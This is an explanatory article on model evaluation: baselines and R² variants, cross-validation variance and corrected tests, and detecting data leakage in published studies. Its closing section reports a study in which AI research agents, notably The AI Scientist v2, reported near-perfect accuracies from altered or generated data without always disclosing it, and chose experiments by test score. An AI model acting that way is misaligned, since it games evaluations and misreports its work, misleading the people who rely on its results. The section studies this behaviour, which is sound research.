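In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, by Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), the error hardly changed but the baseline did. They collected 2,290 published results for the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Forecasters predicted each score from only a written description of the test, without its name or results.

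In a pilot, seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each. Their MAE was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the mean, so their skill was only 0.10. The language model GPT-5 had a lower error on the same items. The table shows its results on three larger or newer sets.

| Test set | Results | GPT-5, MAE | Mean of the test set, MAE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2023–2024 | 767 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 0.31 |
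| Published 2025 | 1,523 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 0.36 |
| Predicted just after release | 79 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 0.41 |

GPT-5's MAE was about the same on all three. Its skill rose because the scores became more spread out, which made a constant guess worse. This baseline is slightly unfair to GPT-5 because it guesses the mean of the test scores, which nobody could know in advance.

GPT-5's error also varied with the type of benchmark, from 12.0 points on multilingual tests to 15.8 on safety tests. Qwen3-32B, a weaker forecaster, also had its lowest error on multilingual tests, at 17.9, but its highest was on mathematics, at 21.4. Without a baseline for each type, we can't tell whether multilingual scores are easier to predict from a description or just closer together. With only 60 multilingual and 63 safety results, chance may also account for part of the difference.

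### Two versions of R-squared

R² is a skill score for squared error with a mean as the baseline. On new data, there are two means to choose from:

- The test-mean version divides the model's squared errors by Σ(y − test mean)².
- The training-mean version divides them by Σ(y − training mean)².

Both versions then subtract the ratio from 1. The training-mean denominator equals the test-mean denominator plus n × (test mean − training mean)², where n is the number of test cases. The training-mean version is therefore never lower, and the two versions are equal only when the two means are equal.

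De Lange and colleagues also trained a model on people aged 45 to 82 (mean age 64.2) and tested it on progressively older groups. Both versions of R² can be calculated from the means and standard deviations they report.

| Ages tested | Mean age | RMSE (years) | R², test mean | R², training mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | 64.2 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55–82 | 66.2 | 5.1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 60–82 | 68.2 | 6.0 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
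| 65–82 | 70.6 | 7.7 | −3.43 | −0.08 |

For ages 60–82, the model's error is well below that of a baseline that uses only the training data, but slightly above that of a baseline that uses the average age of the people being tested.

However, the table is a poor guide to how the model would do on older people. The model's average prediction was about 64.2 years in every group, but a model that can distinguish older brains from younger ones should give a higher average for the oldest group. The scaling step may be responsible. If the team centred each test group's brain measurements on that group's own median, the typical 70-year-old brain would have scaled measurements similar to those of a typical brain from the training set. De Lange and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the difference in mean age between the training and test sets.

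The gap between the two versions can be much larger in small folds. In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, Simmons (2026) re-examined a psychology paper that had reported very negative cross-validated R² values for simple models. In one sample of 113 people, the model used each person's condition, one of two, to predict their rating on a nine-point scale. One test fold of 11 people had an R² of −8.08. The mean rating in that fold was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data, and no rating in the fold was below 7. Those figures are consistent with nine ratings of 9, one of 8 and one of 7. With those ratings, the training-mean version of R² would be about +0.06.

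The average R² for this sample was −0.88 with ten folds and +0.03 with three, even though three-fold models train on less data. A mean calculated from 11 people fits those 11 unusually well, so small folds give the test-mean baseline a bigger advantage. Across all 15 samples in the paper, Simmons found almost the same average errors on new data as on the training data, which is strong evidence against the overfitting that the negative values suggested. *The out-of-sample R²* also found in simulations that averaging R² over folds, with the test mean as the baseline, gave values far too low in small samples. Pooling the squared errors and comparing them with a training-mean baseline was unbiased.

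Software packages differ in which version they report. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts 3, 2 and 1, and the training mean was 0.

| Calculation | Used by | "R²" |
|---|---|---|
| Test mean | scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* | −3 |
| Training mean | SmartPLS, under the name Q²predict | 0.43 |
| Squared correlation of predictions and answers | The R package caret, according to Simmons | 1 |

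The squared correlation can be 1, its maximum, even when a model gets the order exactly backwards. When all the test answers are equal, R² should be minus infinity for any imperfect prediction, but scikit-learn's `r2_score` returns 0 by default, the same score as a model that always predicts the mean. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) describes similar confusion among chemists.

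The training-mean version is more practical because a forecaster could have used that mean. However, its baseline becomes too easy to beat when the test cases lie far from the training cases, as *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* points out. Authors whose training and test means differ should report both versions.

A score near zero doesn't always mean that the inputs are uninformative. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, calculates how much of the outcome's variance p inputs must explain in the population before least squares, fitted to n cases and tested by leave-one-out, can be expected to match the mean:

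1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1) / (p + 1 + (n − p − 1) × D).

D is 1 when every case has equal influence on the fit, and lower when a few cases dominate. With 100 cases and 10 inputs, the threshold is at least 12%. It rises to 19% for a design with skewed, correlated inputs, for which Tipton found a D of 0.549. A model below the threshold may still beat the mean if the team collects more data.

### Case mix

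For a classifier, the difficulty of the test set depends partly on how common each class is. Suppose a medical test correctly identifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 90% | 32% |
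| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 50% | 95% |
| Skill, from error rates | 0.80 | −1.00 |

Both columns use the same classifier and threshold. Accuracy stays at 90% only because the two detection rates happen to be equal.

Detection rates can also change, because some cases are easier to detect than others. A test that finds 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones will find 88% of cancers in a hospital where four fifths are advanced, but 67% in a screening programme where four fifths are early. Reporting results by subgroup lets readers recalculate the figure for their own mix of cases. *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* similarly reports the worst MAE in any age band alongside the overall MAE.

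A test set may also lack a kind of case altogether. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained models to draw boxes around signs of six diseases in 3,288 grape images. One model drew 12,221 boxes on 5,156 images of cassava, maize and tomato, where every box is a false alarm. About two thirds were labelled mosaic virus, a disease that accounted for only 5% of the training boxes. The precision measured on grape images does not count these errors.

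The people who labelled the dataset had mostly boxed whole leaves for mosaic virus but small spots for the other diseases. When Wang shrank the mosaic boxes and retrained the model, false alarms on other crops fell by 66%. The model's average precision for mosaic virus on grape images also fell, from 0.76 to 0.46. Someone choosing by the grape score alone would have kept the original model, which produced about three times as many false alarms on other crops.

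### When the error changes but the model doesn't

The same model can score differently in different evaluation software. Wang's main metric, mAP50, averages precision over different confidence thresholds and over the six diseases, and counts a box as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5. One set of weights for the small YOLO11n model scored 0.845 in the Ultralytics software and 0.836 in pycocotools. A larger model, RT-DETR-l, scored 0.843 in pycocotools, so comparing that score with YOLO11n's Ultralytics score would wrongly rank YOLO11n higher. The 0.009 difference between programs is more than half of the 0.015 gap between the best and worst of Wang's five models.

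Dropping hard cases also lowers the error. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its MAE on the 79 newest results was 14.1 points. The MAE was 9.3 on the 23 predictions where it reported more than 50% confidence, which implies about 16 on the other 56. Leaving out uncertain cases is legitimate if users can do without those predictions, but the author should report how many were dropped and recalculate the baseline on the remaining cases.

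Filling in missing test values can lower the measured error of a predictor that resembles the filling method. Suppose a temperature sensor fails for 20 hours out of 100, and someone fills each gap with the last reading. A forecast that repeats the last value then has zero error for those 20 hours. If it misses by 1 degree on average in the other 80, its MAE falls from 1.0 to 0.8 degrees. Evaluators should score predictions only against measured values.

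Changing from millimetres to centimetres divides the MAE by ten but does not change a skill score, because the baseline's error shrinks by the same factor. Percentage errors change when the scale's zero moves. Predicting 12 °C when the truth is 10 °C is an error of 20% in Celsius, 7% in Fahrenheit and 0.7% in kelvin. Taking logarithms does change the skill score, because it gives more weight to errors on small values.

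Brain-age researchers often apply a correction that uses the answer itself. Models tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, so researchers fit a straight line, predicted age = a × true age + b, and calculate

corrected age = predicted age + true age − (a × true age + b).

A useless model that predicts 64 for everyone has a = 0 and b = 64, so its corrected predictions equal the true ages and its error is zero. In the study by de Lange and colleagues, the correction lowered the MAE from 4.14 to 2.97 years in UK Biobank and from 7.40 to 6.00 years in Cam-CAN. The correction is useful for comparing brain-age gaps between groups of different ages, but only the uncorrected error shows how well the model predicts.

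### What a skill score can't correct

Two skill scores are comparable only if their baselines match. In the temperature example, two papers could report 0.71 against the training mean and −0.25 against the seasonal average for the same forecasts. A reader can convert one score into the other only if the papers give both baselines' errors on the same test cases. Baselines with the same name can also differ, since a last-value forecast made a day ahead is much harder to beat than one made a month ahead.

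Skill scores also include any advantage that the split gives a predictor. In the six-record rainfall example at the start, the rule that copied the neighbouring station had a skill of 1 − 25/105 = 0.76 against the training mean under the random split. Under the chronological split it could only predict the training mean, so its skill was 0. Dividing by the baseline's error adjusted for how far the test values lay from the training mean, but not for the presence of the neighbour's record in the training data.

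## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Suppose two predictors have MAEs of 4.0 and 4.2 days. The first may be better, or it may have had easier cases or a lucky shuffle or random seed. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how much the gap would vary if someone repeated the whole study. The "±" beside a score often measures only part of that variation.

| What varies | How to see its effect | Figure that includes it |
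|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Refit on the same split | Standard deviation over seeds |
| Split | Reshuffle the same data | Standard deviation over repeated splits |
| Test cases | Compare the errors of individual test cases | Standard error on a held-out set |
| Dataset collected | Collect another dataset | Interval that allows for new training cases as well as new test cases |

Many papers, especially on deep networks, train several times on one split with different random seeds and report the spread of the scores. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, point out that such reruns do not account for chance in which cases are in the test set. If the algorithm has no random element, the reported spread is zero. A standard deviation over folds reflects more sources of variation, but it measures how much scores vary between folds, not the uncertainty of their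 average.

Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles reduces only part of the variance in the score. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide that variance into split noise, which more shuffles reduce, and sampling variance, which remains regardless of the number of shuffles.

Extra splits are still worthwhile if the alternative is a single split. In tests by Eve and colleagues on tissue images and written reviews, averaging over 20 random splits reduced the noise from test cases as much as making a single test set up to 11 times larger.

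### Why fold scores are not independent

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. An unusual patient affects nine of the ten models and is a test case for the tenth. Fold scores tend to rise and fall together from one dataset to another, so ten fold scores provide less information than ten separate studies would.

Suppose an evaluator subtracts one predictor's score from the other's in each of J folds. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

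σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

An ordinary paired t-test uses s²/J instead, where s² is the sample variance of the differences. This is too small because it leaves out the second term and because s² averages only σ² × (1 − ρ), as positively correlated differences vary less within a sample.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that sets ρ equal to the share of cases in the test fold. The standard error then becomes

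s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train),

and the evaluator compares the mean difference divided by this standard error with a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. In ten-fold cross-validation, n_test/n_train is 1/9.

| Rounds of ten folds | Differences | Ordinary standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.316 s | 0.459 s | 1.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.100 s | 0.348 s | 3.48 |
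| 30 | 300 | 0.058 s | 0.338 s | 5.86 |

The ordinary standard error shrinks towards zero as more rounds are run, but the corrected one never falls below s/3. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) lists ordinary and corrected p-values side by side and notes that the corrected statistic can grow only with more subjects.

Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 differences, a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives p = 0.000055, but the corrected test gives p = 0.091, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

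The correction is easy to misapply. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) multiplies the variance by 1 + n_test/n_train, which adds 12% to the standard error. The correct formula adds 50% for one round of five folds, and more for the 15 scores in that study. Another mistake is to apply the formula to each round's average score. These averages are much more strongly correlated with each other than single-fold scores are, so the correction is too weak.

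Switching to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't help, because it also assumes independent differences. With only five folds, it also cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. *HGPRGDel* (2026) points out that the test's two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, even if one method wins every fold.

### Why one cross-validation cannot reveal its own variance

The corrected test assumes a value for the correlation because it can't be estimated from the data. The fold differences provide a sample mean and a sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, the variance and the correlation. Suppose ten folds give a mean difference of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.030. Every row below fits those results equally well.

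| Assumed correlation | Standard error | Mean divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0.0095 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 (corrected test) | 0.0138 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0315 | 1.1 |

The 5% threshold is 2.26, so the difference is significant under the first two assumptions but not the third. Bates and colleagues cite Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that no variance estimator based on a single cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution. The real correlation depends on the algorithm and the dataset, and using the size of the test fold to estimate it is only a convenient guess.

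### How often published tests ignore the problem

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. Of the 1,875 studies that compared performance, 54% did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval. Only 210 described a test on fold results clearly enough for the team to judge, and 204 of those (97%) used a test that assumes the folds are independent. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code.

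To measure the consequences, Zeng and colleagues drew samples of 100 to 2,000 cases from four large datasets. They made two copies of each sample, independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models had equal expected performance, so every significant difference was a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level should produce a false positive at most 5% of the time.

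With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test gave false positives about 19% of the time, averaged over 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise and tuning method. With 30 rounds the rate was 77%, and it approached 100% as the number of rounds increased. This happens because any finite dataset slightly favours one of two equally good models, and a test that counts each reshuffle as new data will find that chance difference significant with enough rounds.

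Entering each case's error separately produced even more false positives. On one dataset, the false-positive rate for a single round rose from 24% with fold averages to 38% with individual cases.

A reader can't rely on "p < 0.05" in such a paper, particularly if the authors used many rounds. But these results don't mean that 97% of the findings are false. A large difference can still be significant under a stricter test, and the cross-validated scores themselves are unaffected.

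### The SHARP test

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), which changes the cross-validation so that it can estimate the missing correlation. The evaluator:

1. Divides the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Cross-validates both predictors separately within each half and averages the differences, which gives one number per half.
3. Repeats this with new random halves, for example 60 times.
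4. Estimates the variance and the correlation from all the pairs, and tests whether the overall mean difference is zero.

The two numbers in a pair are independent because the halves share no cases, so the typical gap between them can be used to estimate the variance. Numbers from different repetitions share cases, so the gaps between them are typically smaller, and the size of that reduction can be used to estimate the correlation.

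SHARP kept the false-positive rate near 5% in almost all of the 420 combinations. The corrected t-test's rate clearly exceeded 5% in 19% of them with five folds and in 44% with ten. But in a second kind of simulation, the corrected test also controlled false positives and detected real differences about as often as SHARP. The evidence for preferring SHARP therefore depends partly on how its inventors built their simulations.

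SHARP's main drawback is that it trains each model on less data. With 200 patients and five folds, ordinary cross-validation trains each model on 160 patients, while SHARP trains it on 80. If one predictor is better with 80 patients and the other with 160, SHARP can favor the wrong one with high confidence for a team that will train on all 200. It suits datasets large enough that halving them barely changes the error. For small samples, Zeng and colleagues suggest the corrected t-test, which needs no extra model fits.

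### How far scores move when only the split changes

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of 12 facial movements in BP4D+, a widely used video dataset. They kept the network and its settings fixed, randomly divided the people into three folds four times, and recorded the F1 score in every fold. For each movement, they multiplied the standard deviation of these scores by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. The margins averaged ±0.065 and ranged from ±0.02 for a common movement to ±0.16 for the rarest, which had few positive examples in any fold. The average margin for AUC was about half as large, at ±0.034.

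Hinduja and colleagues then listed 17 published methods from 2021 to 2026, whose mean F1 scores on this dataset range from 0.627 to 0.668. Most successive gains were between 0.005 and 0.026. Since the whole range is only 0.041, they conclude that the ranking within it is unreliable.

The warning is sound, but ±0.065 is too wide a margin for those published scores. It applies to one movement in one fold, whereas each published score averages 12 movements over all the folds. With five folds instead of three, the margin grew to ±0.099 because each fold held fewer people, although the five folds together still test everyone.

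The standard deviations give a rough margin for the average. If the three folds vary independently, the margin is about ±0.013 when the movements also vary independently and ±0.038 when they all rise and fall together. For the difference between two papers that used different folds, the margins are ±0.018 and ±0.053. A gain of 0.005 is well within both, while a gain of 0.026 exceeds only the smaller one, so it could be real. None of these margins includes the uncertainty from which people were recorded.

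### Comparing two predictors on the same cases

Scoring both predictors on the same cases removes much of the noise, because a hard case usually raises both predictors' errors. The invented example below gives absolute errors in days for five patients.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 2 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Predictor B | 1 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
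| A minus B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

The standard error of the mean difference, calculated from the last row, is 0.32 days. If A and B had been tested on different patients with the same spread of errors, the standard error would be 2.6 days, and a one-day gap could easily be due to chance.

With a realistic number of patients and several records for each, the evaluator can get an interval by resampling:

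1. Check that both predictors scored exactly the same cases.
2. Draw patients at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains, and take all the records of each patient drawn.
3. Calculate the metric for both predictors on these records and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing single records instead of patients usually makes the interval too narrow. If the claim is about new hospitals, the evaluator should draw whole hospitals, though a handful of hospitals will give only a very rough interval.

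On a held-out set, this interval is valid for the two fitted models, but it doesn't show whether the same method would still score better after training on other data. Resampling out-of-fold predictions never refits the models, so it leaves out the variation due to training. O'Connell and Speiser show that this omission is harmless in large samples if the score is the same smooth loss that the model minimizes, as when ordinary logistic regression is scored by log-loss. It can matter for other scores. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, DeLong's test, a standard test for AUC that also treats the models as fixed, had a false-positive rate of 21% on one dataset after a single round of ten-fold cross-validation.

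An evaluator with out-of-fold predictions should therefore also run the corrected t-test on the fold differences. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) matches a method to each type of comparison: resampling whole subjects when the predictions are for the same records, the corrected t-test when the scores come from the same folds, and an unpaired test with both variances enlarged when the scores come from different splits.

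Comparing many models increases the chance of a false positive. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) compares every pair of four image models, six tests in all, and adjusts the p-values by Holm's method. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on, and keeps each adjusted value at least as large as the one before it.

A test on one dataset supports a claim only about the population that dataset came from. Zeng and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon test on one difference per dataset when there are six or more datasets. This is valid because separate datasets share no cases. With five datasets, the lowest possible p-value is again 0.0625.

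### An interval for a single predictor

Intervals around a single cross-validated score are also often too narrow, as Roth's 55% coverage figure suggested. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 inputs and found that the usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it estimates uncertainty and has nothing to do with tuning. The evaluator:

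1. Sets one of ten folds aside and cross-validates on the other nine.
2. Fits a model on those nine folds and measures its error on the fold set aside.
3. Squares the difference between the two error estimates.
4. Subtracts the part that comes from the small size of the outer fold, which is the variance of its case errors divided by the number of cases in it.
5. Averages the result over all ten folds and about 200 reshuffles.

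The average estimates the mean squared difference between a cross-validated error and the fitted model's true error. After a small adjustment for sample size, its square root replaces the usual standard error. In a fuller set of runs with the same 90-case design, the usual intervals missed the true error 28% of the time. The new intervals missed it 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide.

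The method needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, so it suits small datasets and fast models. It is often unnecessary when cases greatly outnumber inputs. For least squares with 20 inputs, the usual intervals became adequate at about 400 cases. Bates and colleagues expect the method can be extended to differences between two models, but have not done so.

### When two papers used different cases

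If two papers tested on different cases and published only averages, a reader can't pair the errors and has to use the wider, unpaired standard error. For accuracy, the averages and the numbers of cases are enough. Suppose one paper reports 84% on 200 independent cases and another 80% on 250. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 250) = 0.036,

so the 95% interval for the 4-point gap runs from −3 to +11 points. The papers don't show which predictor is more accurate, and they don't show that the two are equally good either.

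Readers can't calculate a standard error from an MAE alone, but they can if the paper also reports the RMSE, because the variance of the absolute errors is RMSE² − MAE². In the brain-age example, the standard errors are about 0.02 years for UK Biobank and 0.21 years for Cam-CAN. Their MAEs differ by 3.26 years, about 15 times the combined standard error, which is far too large to be due to chance even if fold dependence makes the standard errors somewhat too small.

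The UK Biobank model still isn't necessarily better, because Cam-CAN covers a much wider range of ages. Only scoring both models on the same people would show which is more accurate.

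## Checking a published figure for leakage

The gap between two papers' error figures can be far too large to be due to chance and still come from leakage in one of them. Significance tests don't reveal this, because a leak can improve the score in every fold and after every reshuffle. A reader has to look for the leak, first in the methods section and then in the code and data, if they are public.

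### Eight questions for a methods section

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted errors in published research into eight types. The table lists a question for each type.

| Question | Example of a leak |
|---|---|
| Did the authors test on cases that they had not used for fitting? | A paper reports how well a model fits its own training cases |
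| Did they fill gaps and oversample using the training cases alone? | Copies of rare cases, made before the split, land on both sides |
| Did they select features using the training cases alone? | A team picks genes by their correlation with the disease in all patients |
| Could one case appear twice? | Two merged image collections share some X-rays |
| Is every input legitimate for the stated use? | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
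| If the claim is about the future, do all test cases come after the training cases? | A team shuffles the years before splitting |
| Are the test cases independent of the training cases? | A study claims to predict mutations in new patients but tests on tissue images from patients in the training set |
| Do the test cases represent the population in the claim? | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases |

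As with any split, the answers depend on how the model will be used. The last question goes beyond the usual sense of leakage, because no information reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates scores.

A reader should also ask whether the authors tried several models on the test set and reported the best. The eight types don't list this separately, though it breaks the same separation between training and test data. Roth found that some of these mistakes barely change the score, so finding one doesn't make a figure worthless. Most papers don't give enough detail to answer all the questions.

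### How many papers leakage affects

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields, drawn from 22 earlier reviews. By its May 2024 update, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Because the list draws on more reviews, the increase doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 648 papers.

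Neither count gives the share of papers with errors, because 21 of the 41 entries don't give the number of papers examined. The other 20 reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, though the share in individual reviews ranged from 15% to 100%. The 55% can't be applied to machine-learning research as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But most reviewers read only the text of each paper, so they would have missed errors in the code. A paper with errors may still reach a correct conclusion.

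### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked one field themselves. Some political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers from 2016 to 2021 on predicting civil war that used a training and a test set and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019).

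The preprint of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction. The table shows the best model of each kind.

| Paper | Measure | Complex, reported | Logistic, reported | Complex, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
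| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Muchlinski's team filled in missing values in the training and test sets together, using a program that uses the outcome to estimate them. Over 95% of the test values were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no test values, so the program used the outcomes to generate most of the test set. The leak helped random forests more than logistic regression because the filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range. A forest can learn such a range, while logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls with an input.

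Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused the training data in which Muchlinski's team had filled in missing values, so their papers have the same leak. Neither of the two published critiques of the Muchlinski paper, one of which was Wang's, identified the error, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski's team revised in response.

Kaufman's team used inputs that revealed the outcome being predicted. Some were other researchers' codings of the same wars, and others, such as the war's duration, were blank unless a war had started. Without these inputs, the best complex model had an accuracy of 0.974, compared with 0.975 for predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome.

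After correction, the complex models led logistic regression by 0.01 at most. Wang's 0.01 lead came from shuffled cross-validation. When Kapoor and Narayanan instead trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, logistic regression led 0.80 to 0.77.

The corrected scores don't show that logistic regression is better. The Muchlinski test set contains only 19 war onsets, which gives an AUC near 0.65 a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.64 and 0.68 are indistinguishable. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to use a different gap-filling program for that paper, which may explain part of the fall from 0.94. For the Colaresi and Wang papers, they kept the original program and ran it separately on the training and test data. That program requires the outcome of every case it fills, so those corrected scores may still be too high. The safest conclusion is that the four papers no longer support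 the claimed advantage.

According to the preprint, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

### Tests an outsider can run

An outsider who has the data can search for test cases that also occur in training. Sorting the rows finds exact copies, while finding near-copies requires a similarity measure and a threshold. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) describes an R package with such a search and applies it to gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples in 14 studies. Even when each test set was a whole study, 21,435 pairs of very similar samples had one member in training and one in the test set. Korkmaz suspects repeat measurements or patients who appear in several studies. The count depends on the threshold, and some unrelated samples may be similar enough to pass it. A search can also miss altered copies, such as a cropped photograph.

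Another test is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline from the raw data, many times. The average AUC should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the procedure is carrying labels from the test set into training, as in the gene-selection experiment by Ambroise and McLachlan. This test misses duplicates and inputs that give away the label, because shuffling breaks those links. For example, two copies of the same X-ray may now have different labels.

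A faster version shuffles the answers but keeps the original predictions. It shows only whether the predictions beat chance. The table gives the share of Korkmaz's simulated datasets on which this version gave a significant result at the 5% level.

| Leak added | No real signal, 100 cases | No real signal, 1,000 cases | Real signal, 100 cases | Real signal, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 57% | 100% |
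| Each person's average outcome | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When datasets had a real signal and 1,000 cases, the faster version of the test flagged all of them, including those without leakage. A significant result from this version is therefore not evidence of leakage.

An outsider can also fit a model on inputs that should carry no information, such as record numbers or the blank border of an image. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) used a similar test to check whether three language models had memorized a public set of programs with known security flaws. Given only each test case's identifier, the models were right about whether the program was vulnerable 50–52% of the time, which is about chance, so they probably hadn't memorized answers by identifier. They might still have recognized the code. A score above chance doesn't always mean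 there is a leak, since a record number may indicate the hospital ward, which a doctor would know anyway.

The opposite check looks for single inputs that predict too well. *bioLeak* flags an input if it reaches an AUC of 0.95 on its own. This would probably have caught some of the inputs in the Kaufman paper, but it can miss weaker ones. When Korkmaz planted a noisy copy of the answer in the ovarian data, the copy's AUC was only 0.77, so the check did not flag it.

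An outsider can check how the authors split the data by training a classifier to tell training cases from test cases without using the outcomes. After a random split, the classifier's cross-validated AUC should be about 0.5. A higher value suggests that the split wasn't random or that the authors prepared the two sets differently. After a split by date or hospital, a higher value is normal. A value of 0.5 doesn't rule out leakage, because duplicate cases and patients who appear in both sets make the sets look alike.

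Finally, an outsider can split the data by a larger unit, such as a whole study, and see whether the score falls sharply. In the ovarian data without planted leaks, the AUC was 0.717 with random folds and 0.682 when each test set was a whole study. Apart from leakage, a drop may also come from less training data or less familiar test cases, as with the training-run forecasts in TEA LEAVES.

Leakage can still inflate a score that does not drop under a coarser split. In another of Korkmaz's examples, 40 people had three records each and the inputs were noise. Adding a column with each person's share of positive outcomes raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though all of a person's records stayed in the same fold.

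### What detection software can do

*bioLeak* combines label shuffling, duplicate search and checks for suspicious inputs in one report. It can also compare a suspect pipeline with a clean one on the same folds. Korkmaz warns that the software can't prove that a pipeline has no leakage. For example, it can't identify samples from the same patient if the dataset doesn't record which patient each came from. Korkmaz has tested the checks only on problems with two classes.

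Other tools analyze code without running it. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) present one for notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. The tool traces each dataset through the code and marks operations that combine information from several rows, such as averaging. It then reports three problems: test rows used in training, preparation steps that use training and test data together, and repeated scoring on the same test set. The tool was 92.9% accurate in the team's evaluation and found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

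The notebooks include tutorials and competition entries, so that 30% isn't an error rate for published research. The figure also includes mistakes that may hardly affect the score, such as scaling all the data together. Finding inputs that give away the answer, or splits that ignore patients or dates, requires knowing what the data mean. The tool can't detect these problems, so it would have missed the error in the Kaufman paper.

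*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added this analysis and automatic repairs to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The evaluation used only 31 files and three student volunteers. Users should check each repair, since one of the paper's own examples applies feature selection to the new test data but then scores the model on the data from before selection. When someone has already used a test set repeatedly, the repair only inserts a placeholder for new test data, which the user still has to find.

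### Leakage by AI research agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them, on an invented classification task. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had not seen those labels could not score much above 80% or 70%. They found no training on test data in 20 runs of each system. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97–100% in four runs after using a subset of the data or generating its own, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this.

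Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

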